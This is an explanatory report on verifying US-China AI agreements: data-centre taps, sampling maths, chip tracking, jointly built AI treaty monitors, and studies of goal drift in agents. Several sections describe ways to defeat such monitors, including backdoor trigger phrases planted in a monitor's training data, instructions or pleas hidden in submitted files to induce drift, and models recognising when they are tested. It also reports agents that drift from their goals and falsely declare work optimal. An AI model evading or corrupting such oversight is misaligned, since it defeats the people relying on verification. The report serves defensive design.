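Most of this system contains no AI. The taps have fixed logic built into their circuits and run no software. The computers that compare hashes and results can be simple enough for mathematicians to prove their programs correct. Checking whether a model is on the approved list also needs only a comparison.

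An AI model could do the screening in step 5, which requires deciding what a workload was for. It might check whether training code matches the declaration, or check a model's answers for signs of prohibited use. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude examines measurements such as a chip's power, memory use and temperature. Claude estimates the size of the model on the chips and whether they are training or running it, then gives a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on.

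This position is fairly safe for a limited AI because it sees only the sampled records, controls no machinery, and cannot send a message unless other parties' computers allow it. It still has to resist instructions hidden in the evidence, and the parties still need to be confident that the model is sound.

If each party uses its own inspector model, the models will sometimes give different outputs in borderline cases, and each difference will block a result because all three clusters must agree. Using the same model on all three would make disagreements less frequent, but all three would then miss the same things. The best compromise is probably to use one agreed model for the released verdict and each party's own model to flag cases for a closer look.

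Cankaya also wants to rescreen old records with newer software. A cheat would then have to evade software that nobody has written yet, which is a strong deterrent. But the parties would have to approve each new version before it could be used to reopen old cases.

### Illustration: what 300 random checks can establish

Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

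$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the workload records are false, 300 random checks have a $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$ probability of finding at least one false record. With 100 checks, the probability is 63%. The verifier needs about 3,000 checks to detect a false rate of 0.1% with 95% probability. A large data centre needs no more checks than a small one to detect the same percentage of cheating with the same probability.

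The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The prover commits to the records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, and it cannot predict the choice.
- The records cover everything that the chips did.
- Every check of a false record exposes it.
- Honest records pass.

The third assumption is reasonable for hashes and exact reruns, but doubtful for an AI model judging what a workload was for. If skilled disguise lets four in five false records pass a check, the 300 checks have a 45% chance of success, and the verifier needs about 1,500 checks to raise that to 95%. The fourth assumption also matters, because if faults cause one honest record in 1,000 to fail, 300 checks a day will produce at least one false failure on about 26% of days.

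Even a small percentage of false records can be a large number. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, and after 300 clean checks, the records of nearly 170 million of that day's requests could still be false. Sampling will therefore catch large-scale cheating but will almost certainly miss one person asking one dangerous question. Repeating the checks every day helps the verifier, because a state that falsified 0.01% of its records would have only a 3% chance of being caught on any one day, but about 59% over a month and more than 99.9% over a year.

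Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical than the computation needed to run a whole model under encryption suggests. According to Cankaya, one AI chip takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed a single request as claimed. Proving all of 17 billion requests would be impractical, but 100 chips could prove a sample of about 11,000 a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work was non-compliant. The verifier's machines would never need to handle the prover's secrets. But these proofs cannot yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and larger models take more computation to prove.

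### Training runs and the Glass Perimeter

The system is better suited to monitoring models that answer users than to monitoring training. A pod of a few hundred chips can answer questions on its own, so the traffic at the tap is a manageable stream of text. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large blocks of numbers. The monitored perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the very fast links inside it. Cankaya lists sampling these links as an open engineering problem. This is a serious limitation for an agreement that requires large training runs to be declared.

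A simplified version of his system, also from 2026, is called Glass Perimeter because the boundary between the two sides' electronics is glass. It hashes each of a model's answers separately. This is easier to explain than hashing arbitrary slices of traffic, but the tap would have to recognise where an answer ends, which requires more complicated and therefore less trustworthy hardware. For disputes, Glass Perimeter suggests a neutral third party's computer in the sealed room or a visit by human analysts.

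The Glass Perimeter also suggests a way to make training easier to audit. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train on their own portions of the data and exchange results only occasionally. An auditor could then rerun one group's work instead of the whole cluster's, if the rerun could be made exact. But the same methods would make it easier to spread a prohibited training run over several small, hidden sites, so an agreement that encouraged these methods for auditing might make undeclared training harder to find.

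### A data centre that both sides guard

Cankaya puts the sealed environment in the prover's building so that no confidential data leaves, even in encrypted form. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer a special data centre that the parties would build together, ideally in a country aligned with neither. Both parties would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed.

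The prover's data centre would produce commitments to its work, either through the protected mode of its AI chips or through monitored network equipment. The prover would later send the encrypted data to the neutral site, where computers would check that it matched the commitments, run the verifier's tests and delete the data. Both sides would learn the results without seeing each other's files.

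A neutral site better protects the verifier, whose tests may be secret, but gives the prover less control. If the agreement collapsed, the host country or a raiding party might seize the building's contents, so each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory without asking the other. Harack and colleagues suggest using several sites in different countries, which would also prevent one host from extracting concessions by threatening to close its site.

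They also describe a way to give the verifier some leverage. The prover's chips could lock a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, so that the prover could not use the model until the verifier released its key after the checks. A company that had spent heavily on training would then have a strong reason to clear up discrepancies quickly. But the verifier could also abuse its key to delay a competitor, and a government that feared falling behind in AI would probably refuse to give a rival that power.

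Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could develop and install separate monitoring hardware in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. Construction of a neutral site could start immediately, but the site would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. They consider the success or failure of such sites a major uncertainty for the whole field, since several of their proposals depend on them.

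### Six kinds of evidence

Both designs depend heavily on one kind of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists. Their layers are:

- security features inside AI chips, which would log and sign a record of the work
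- network taps, which would copy the data that chips exchange
- sensors for power, heat and similar measurements, which would show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The verifier would use the sensors to check whether the chips' power use matched the declared work. If a declared job should have taken 1,000 chips ten days but they drew full power for fifteen, the verifier would ask about the other five days. The prover could answer that its software was inefficient, so the verifier would also need a good estimate of how long the job should have taken.

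Baker and colleagues consider the staff-based layers the easiest to introduce, because they don't need new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers could be more precise, but cheaters will probably be able to get around them until much more research is done. The protected modes of today's chips are a particular worry, since Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. If the chips proved too insecure to rely on, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

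The proposals differ in what they demand:

| Proposal | Access | What stays secret | Claimed readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-trust system | Taps on each pod, a sealed room on site, physical inspection | Everything except hashes and agreed results | Existing parts, but untested as a whole; deployment should take weeks or months | Target below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
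| Glass Perimeter | As above | As above | Early; mostly engineering work | Depends on combining existing parts cheaply |
| Mutually verified data centre | Inspection of the prover's site and a jointly guarded neutral one | The prover's files and the verifier's tests | About five years of serious effort | Major investment in equipment and buildings |
| Six layers | From staff interviews to features inside chips | Models, data and code, if the technical layers work | Staff-based layers soonest; technical layers need research | From simple reporting schemes to $120 billion for new chips |

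The 10% figure in the first row is a requirement that Cankaya set for political reasons, not an estimate of the system's cost. Nobody can estimate that cost reliably until engineers measure how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. If the traffic is far larger than the stream of questions and answers, recording it all will be much more expensive.

### Undeclared data centres

Baker and colleagues treat searching for secret data centres and checking declared ones as separate tasks. They argue that verification is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest route. If a state has a 95% chance of being caught when it falsifies records and a 30% chance when it builds a hidden cluster, it will build the cluster. Spending money on better taps would then not raise the chance of catching it.

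Their main technical answer is to track the chips. Advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could register them there and check the locations of random samples throughout the chips' working lives. Under the same sampling formula, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip if a state had moved 1% of its registered chips to a secret site. Factory registration would not cover chips that already exist, and Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million for data centres in 2023. Inspectors would have to find those using sales records, satellites and informers.

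Harack and colleagues note that even rough data on a country's power grid can also reveal a large undisclosed site. But a detailed map of the grid would be very useful to an enemy, so they suggest comparing the prover's figures with the verifier's estimates inside a secure computing environment. The comparison could still leak information, because a verifier might enter false estimates to locate other important installations, and the prover might learn how much foreign intelligence already knows.

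Armed forces are unlikely to reveal where all their computers are, so Harack and colleagues propose putting military data centres in sealed shipping containers. Both sides would inspect each container, and its owner could then move it anywhere while sensors showed that nobody had opened it. In principle, though, a rival could locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing the sensors' reaction. Harack and colleagues call the container proposal highly speculative, and armed forces seem unlikely to accept it soon.

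Even a successful search will leave some chips unaccounted for. Harack and colleagues consider a flawless verification system that covers 80% of a country's computing hardware, and conclude that how much the gap should worry a verifier depends on the agreement's purpose. The missing 20% might be tolerable if the agreement limited only the very largest training runs, but not if it aimed to prevent all work on a dangerous capability.

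### Tampered equipment and hidden channels

A state might also interfere with the monitoring equipment at a declared site. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any components. The change is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore treats every chip from another country as untrustworthy, however thorough the inspection.

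His system compensates by using duplicate taps from separate supply chains. These would compute the same hashes, so an attacker would have to sabotage all of them in the same way. Switching a tap off would not help, because the verifier would notice the missing hashes. The attacker would have to make the tap produce false hashes that later reruns would not expose. Guards, cameras and inspections would protect the wiring. Baker and colleagues add that both sides should use the same simple, published designs, scan the finished devices and take a random sample of them apart.

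Maintenance complicates all of this because AI chips fail often, and every repair is an opportunity to install something else. Harack and colleagues say that either an inspector would have to oversee each replacement or the verifier would have to accept some risk. At a site with tens of thousands of chips, overseeing every replacement could require inspectors to be there all the time.

The prover could also bypass the tap by sending data out through other channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. Cankaya thinks that blocking these channels completely is unrealistic, but that filters and deliberate radio noise could hold them below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a stolen or secretly trained model of one terabyte would take about 250 years to send out. Ordinary text could be sent at around twenty words a second, faster than most people read. The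 limit would therefore make it very hard to move models out but do little to prevent their secret use. Even a few leaked bits may matter in the sealed environment, where the verifier's own machines handle secrets, so that small area needs much stricter protection.

A secret job could also run for a while inside a monitored pod without sending anything out. One countermeasure is to fill all the pod's memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments, which leaves no room for a hidden program. This interrupts normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the drives need filling as well.

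### Research that leaves little trace

Some proposed agreements would restrict research as well as computing, so that better training methods don't undermine a limit on computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could verify such restrictions. It cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or around $10^{21}$ operations, to develop. That is 100,000 times less than the $10^{26}$ threshold in the hypothetical agreement on training runs. Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for thousands of chips working for months, so the layers would not detect most of this research.

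Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 possible measures, many of them for finding people and documents rather than chips. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, which is few enough to make whistleblowing worthwhile. He cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Laboratories that continued with permitted work could register their research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors.

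An AI monitor could help at these declared laboratories by reading all their code and reporting only passages that appear to break the rules. According to Scher, inspectors would need to know that the AI had reviewed the right code every time, and the AI would have to be competent, hard to trick and free of any tendency to sabotage the verification. Defining a violation may be just as hard, since the same change to a training program could be a harmless repair or a real advance.

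Large data centres offer another chance to detect secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually want to try its discoveries on a bigger cluster. If AI reviewers compared every training program on monitored clusters with known methods, an unexplained new technique would stand out. This would keep secret discoveries away from the largest declared sites, though a state could still test them on a hidden cluster if it had one big enough.

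Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get harder as AI systems take over research. A covert project now needs both chips and rare specialists, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do the specialists' work, the project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. He therefore suggests limiting the development of models that can do AI research and guarding the weights of any that exist, but doubts that company security could keep out a well-funded state.

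## Building and testing the monitor together

Network taps and random sampling would give a monitor evidence that is hard to fake, but rival governments would still have to agree on the model that judges it. Beijing would suspect an American model, and Washington a Chinese one. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). One possible answer is for the rivals to build the monitor together, in roughly these stages:

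1. Write down what the monitor must detect.
2. Train a model for the job, or choose an existing one.
3. Inspect its code and training data.
4. Let each side test it privately.
5. Run joint tests on staged violations.
6. Seal the approved version and confirm by its hash that this is the version in use.

Researchers have tried parts of the sequence on commercial AI models and ordinary software, but nobody is known to have gone through all of it for a treaty monitor.

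### Writing the specification

A promise not to train dangerous AI in secret is too vague for a program to check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims. One claim might be that no undeclared training job used more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used by every earlier job whose final weights it started from. This wording would cover a company that splits one large run into three smaller ones. A narrow list of claims also lets the parties keep their weights, data and test sets private, as Amodo points out in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

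The two governments could find out cheaply whether they mean the same thing by a violation. Each would label the same few hundred example cases as permitted or prohibited, without seeing the other's labels. If they disagree on a fraction $d$ of the cases, any monitor must contradict one of them on each disputed case. Its average agreement with the two governments, $\bar{a}$, therefore cannot exceed

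$$\bar{a} = 1 - \frac{d}{2}.$$

If there is disagreement on 10% of cases, the ceiling is 95%. Better training cannot raise it, so the diplomats would have to revisit the agreement's wording.

Someone also has to supply the examples. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary by Dong from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for countries to agree on what to test and what evidence to require, but notes that where the test data comes from remains a political matter. A monitor trained mostly on one country's examples may do worse in another.

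### Choosing a model

The cheapest option is an existing model with published weights, which both sides can download and examine. The Associated Press notes that most of the leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies favour open ones. A candidate could therefore easily be Chinese, and American officials would want to know what its developer had trained it to do.

Training a new model together would avoid that problem but might help each side learn the other's methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) weighs the risks of such joint work, with the United States and China as its case study, and concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. A small model built for one narrow task would probably reveal little about how to build a leading general-purpose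 one.

Joint training would also let each government check the weights by repeating the training at home and comparing the results, provided the teams record the data, the training program, the random numbers and the type of chip. Differences in rounding would make an exact match difficult, as they do when a verifier reruns a data centre's work, but training is much easier to repeat for a small model than for a large one. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights after training or added unrecorded data.

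### The OpenMined trial

The best-known demonstration of joint inspection took place in 2024. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for computing on data the user cannot see, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A government tester may not want a developer to see its questions, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. The task was to put the institute's questions to Anthropic's model without either organisation seeing what the other had supplied.

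Neither Anthropic nor the institute risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

Each organisation set up a server holding its real asset and a mock version with invented content in the same format. A researcher could study the mock versions, write a test program that worked on them, and submit it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Staff at both organisations then independently reviewed the program and rules, and signed the code if they approved.

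The program ran in a trusted execution environment on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The hardware signed a record of every layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program, so each organisation could check that nothing had changed since it gave its approval. The two servers then sent over the real model and questions, both encrypted. Only the researcher who had started the job received the results. The environment then shut down and erased all remaining data.

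All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people took about 96% of the time. Trask and colleagues consider this the main finding, and want future research to shorten the process of reaching agreement. Some participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon. Two governments that suspect each other would probably want more detail and take far longer than half an hour to approve a program.

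The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a program and run it on files they did not show each other. It did not test the protections against an attacker. It also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

Harack thinks developers and regulators could apply the approach at scale today. That seems plausible for smaller commercial models, but the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary describes two limitations that make it doubtful for a treaty. Such hardware usually offers little protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and it does not suit the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. The second limitation matters less for a small monitor. Everyone must also trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys, which in the trial was American.

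### The same method with real secrets

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

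Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a developer that sees test prompts in advance to a student who sees the exam questions early. Contracts already barred Google from keeping testers' prompts, and the double-blind method adds technical protection. But the tests ran on Google's cloud, so the testers depended on hardware controlled by the company they were testing. A foreign verifier in a Chinese or American data centre would be in much the same position, except that its host might be trying to break in.

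If both governments hold the weights of a jointly built monitor, each can test it at home on whatever it likes, without needing a protected chip to keep its tests private. However, each can also use its copy to practice disguising violations. Alternatively, the governments could lock the approved weights inside a protected environment and allow each side a fixed number of private tests. This would make such practice harder but not impossible, because a government that helped to train the monitor could probably build a close imitation.

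### What formal proof can add

A test shows how a program behaves only on the inputs somebody tried, while a formal proof shows that it obeys a stated rule on every input the proof covers. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that the code would not crash under stated conditions.

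A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so rivals don't have to trust Claude. They only have to trust Rocq and agree that the specification matches what they want, which is similar to Omohundro's scaffolding. The proofs also apply to the compiled machine code, so they would catch a mistake in translating the program for the chip. One bug the project found appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

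The parties could try to prove that the program around the monitor's model releases only the agreed answers and erases its memory between cases. This would require new proofs, because the published ones cover only certain properties of single-threaded programs for one family of chips, in a simulated Linux environment.

None of this shows that a neural network judges well. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that software can be proved correct only after someone has specified how it should behave. The parties cannot write an exact specification for detecting "a training run disguised as permitted work".

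A written specification is useful even if nobody tries to prove that the code meets it. Anthropic tested how well its Claude Mythos 5 model could find 21 known bugs in which software breaks one of its own rules. The model found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code should obey, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Both governments could use their own models to check the monitor's code against its specification.

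The same project found faults in software that is supposed to check other software. One was in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that controls which code may start, and could have let the chip run unverified code. Caliptra's makers fixed the flaw before Anthropic's article appeared, but such a fault might defeat the kind of hardware check that OpenMined's trial relied on. The researchers also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux component that checks whether certain programs are safe to run.

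Cryptographic proofs can fail in a similar way. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's proof software to "prove" a better result than Google's, without any scientific advance. Google has since fixed the software, and its scientific claims are unaffected. For a treaty, each government could write its own checker from the shared specification and accept a proof only if both checkers accept it.

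### Secret tests and staged violations

Published tests can make a model look better than it is. Anthropic also asked nine models about the same 21 bugs without showing them any code, to see which bugs they would recognise. Each of 12 bugs was recognised by at least one model. Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, found 10 of those 12 when it reviewed the code, but only five of the nine that no model had recognised. The unfamiliar bugs may have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A monitor's developers should still assume it will do worse on violations it has never seen.

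Each government could therefore write its own staged violations and hide them from the other government and from the team that trains the monitor. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 staged violations, that rules out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for sampled workload records. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% or more would require it to catch 299 out of 299. These results apply only to violations like the ones in the test, so the monitor could still miss a trick that nobody thought of.

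Private testing also creates a bad incentive, because a government that finds a trick the monitor misses can keep quiet and use it later. To limit this, each side could publish a hash of its test set in advance, run the tests in a protected environment, and have the score sent to both sides automatically. Anthropic already does something similar in its public ledger of software flaws, where it publishes the hash of a finding while the details are secret so that readers can later check the full report against it. A government that had committed to its test set this way could not quietly drop the tests that the monitor failed. It could still leave its best trick out of the set, and then only the other side's tests might expose it.

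Joint tests have the opposite problem, because both sides learn what the monitor looks for. Suppose that the parties stage 200 violations together and the monitor misses ten. Each government then has ten methods of cheating that work. The team can retrain the monitor on those ten, but running them again would mostly show that it had memorised them, so the parties need new cases for every new version. They could release only the total score, although the engineers would then have little idea of what to repair. A sensible compromise might be to share some failures for repair and keep a large reserve of unused tests on each side. (Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes any good score less convincing.)

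### Flaws planted in the weights

Deliberately planted flaws are the hardest to find. An engineer working for one government could add training examples in which a certain harmless-looking phrase always accompanies the answer "no violation", and the network might learn this connection. Since the phrase never appears in the tests, the monitor's scores would not change. Years later, that government could use the phrase to hide a prohibited run by putting it in the run's files.

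Random testing has no realistic chance of finding such a phrase. If it consists of six words from a list of 50,000, there are

$$50{,}000^6 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{28}$$

possibilities. A million tests a second would take about 500 trillion years to try them all. Researchers can search more cleverly by studying the weights, but a failed search would not prove that there is nothing to find.

Inspecting the training data is more promising. Each government could examine every example and remove any it disliked. They could then repeat the training to confirm that the approved data had produced the weights. This works best with a small dataset, since reviewers could easily overlook a few strange examples among billions. Simple software could also remove comments and rename variables in any code before the monitor reads it, which would destroy many hidden phrases but also some evidence.

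Another remedy is for each side to build its own monitor, with an investigation if either raises an alarm. If each monitor misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If China has planted a flaw in its monitor that always clears Chinese violations, the American monitor still catches 90% of them, so the combined miss rate for those violations rises to 10%. A single monitor with the same flaw would miss all of them.

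Using two separately built monitors would give the parties more false alarms, and the two models might share mistakes if they learned from similar public text. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes simple computers for making comparisons, which each side can secure by itself. These could also compare the two models' verdicts. Nobody seems to have tested separately built treaty monitors against each other.

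### Sealing the approved version

After the tests, both governments would compute a hash of the weights, the surrounding code, the instructions and the settings, and each would keep a copy. A matching hash shows that the right files are on the machine, but somebody could still run another model and present its answer as the monitor's.

A trusted execution environment can rule this out if the parties trust the chip. Trask and colleagues put the resulting loss of speed at under 5%. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular reply. It uses about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

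FlashProve is still much faster than the system described in Cankaya's overview, which put the time to prove one request to a 13-billion-weight model at about 13 minutes. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, for a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. A request of 1,024 tokens should therefore take around nine seconds to prove, and checking the proof takes about 17 more. If the speed held for much longer inputs, a monitor that read 100,000 tokens of code would need about 15 minutes to prove each verdict, and four chips could prove 300 verdicts a day.

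Someone could also tamper with the monitor's instructions without changing its weights, so a proof should cover both. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a follow-up designed to check a company's model, its hidden instructions and its numerical precision without revealing the weights or instructions. In trials with five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of calculations. This is encouraging because if valid calculations were sometimes rejected at random, a cheating government could dismiss a real failure as another error.

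FlashProve comes with a mathematical proof that its method is sound, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match. Experts have to compare the three by hand. The source code is public, so Chinese and American experts could each do this for themselves.

### Working with a rival

American and Chinese nuclear scientists have worked together on preventing accidents and theft, so technical cooperation on a sensitive subject is possible, but it is fragile. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident the following year, the Chinese military did not connect the American defence secretary's call on a crisis telephone line. A 2015 agreement not to steal trade secrets for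 commercial advantage depended on judging each government's intent, and neither government trusted the other to do that.

The last case is a reason to write a precise specification. The others suggest that a dispute over Taiwan could halt work on the monitor for reasons unrelated to AI. Each government should therefore have everything it needs to finish and run the tests alone.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could conduct research on verification that both would trust, and stress that the possible methods differ in maturity and need more testing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and proposes instead that each country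 make progress on safety separately but in parallel.

Two separately built monitors would fit that approach better than one built jointly. The governments would need to agree only on the specification and the format of the tests. Each could then build a monitor at home, test it on its own data centres, and exchange it for the other's when relations allowed.

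## Returning the monitor to a saved state

A matching hash shows that the monitor starts as the version both governments approved, but its behavior may drift as it reads files. Shulman wanted operators to return his emulated inspectors to saved states at regular intervals. Operators of a modern monitor could do the same by discarding the running copy and reloading the approved one. How much this helps depends on what caused the drift.

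Reloading the weights reverses only drift from further training. To remove drift caused by lasting memory, operators must also restore the notes, instructions and tools. A long session changes no stored files, but it can still cause drift by filling the model's context (all the text the model can draw on at that moment) with evidence and the model's own earlier output. Only ending the session clears the context. A properly frozen monitor can drift only during a long session, so resets mainly serve to end its sessions, with some added protection against tampering.

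An incomplete reset can leave the fault in place. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to keep improving a program for graphics chips but repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, even after restarts. Each restart resumed the agent's old session, including its accumulated text.

### Drift in a trading simulation

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied drift within a single session by putting AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each three-month step, the agent sees new prices and can buy or sell. News articles and emails from investors push it towards the other goal without directly telling it to change. If it gives way, favourable news coverage follows.

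The drift score compares the agent's investments with and without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 runs. After 30 steps with a plainly worded goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most in the profit version. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift in every model.

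In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit first, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a set size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were continuing a pattern in their context rather than losing track of a distant instruction. The evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

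The explanation, if right, is especially worrying for a treaty monitor, because nearly all its cases will be innocent. After 500 verdicts of "no violation" in one session, the model would have a very strong pattern to continue. Ending the session after each case would remove that pattern.

Errors can accumulate in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes when they could see their past ones, and performance improved when a model could see only its most recent turns. This remedy suits only tasks in which early steps don't matter later. Some models may not need it, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

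### Newer models can inherit drift

Later models drift much less in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, under the same kind of pressure but with the goal stated more explicitly. None of them drifted over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and in a version where the goal changed halfway through, only GPT-5.1 did.

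These results suggest that a freshly reset monitor should not be given the full transcript of its predecessor's work, because the transcript might restore the drift that the reset removed. The risk depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to sort patients, most models recovered. Comparing a log with a declaration is perhaps closer to sorting patients than to running a fund, since it leaves the model fewer choices.

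The models in these tests are well behind today's best. But a treaty monitor might be too, since the parties would need time to examine it and would then keep it unchanged for years.

### Rules that lapse during a session

A prover could try to cause drift through the files it submits. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and one rule to follow throughout, then placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. In one experiment, the rule required the agent to reuse a stored login check for speed, while the comments argued for repeating the check for security. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly continued to obey it.

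The agents were much less likely to abandon security for speed. Saebo and colleagues conclude that drift is easier to cause when the rule conflicts with values the model learned in training. A narrow treaty monitor might well have such rules. It would have to ignore dangerous security flaws in a laboratory's code if the agreement doesn't cover them, and a state could fill its files with pleas for the monitor to attend to those flaws.

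Some rules also weaken over a long conversation, even without pressure to break them. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models formatting rules to follow during a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and in 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number in every run at both turns. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this difference between prohibitions and requirements, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost perfectly throughout.

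Gamage used formatting rules as stand-ins for serious ones and has not tested whether bans on revealing secrets weaken at the same rate. Still, the parties could not assume that a monitor was following its prohibitions just because its reports were complete and in the correct form. They would do better to enforce the most important prohibitions outside the model, such as with a filter that passes only "yes" or "no". For the rest, Gamage recommends repeating the rules during the session or ending the session before compliance weakens. Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below half after about 11 turns in Mistral Large 3 and about seven in Qwen 3.5.

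In very long sessions, the software around a model often replaces the earlier text with a summary to save space, and *Governance Decay* (2026) found that the summary can silently leave out the operator's rules. Keeping the exact text of each rule outside the summary is an easy remedy, but it fails if later text successfully impersonates the operator. A monitor that starts each case from its original instructions needs no summary unless a single case is too long for its context.

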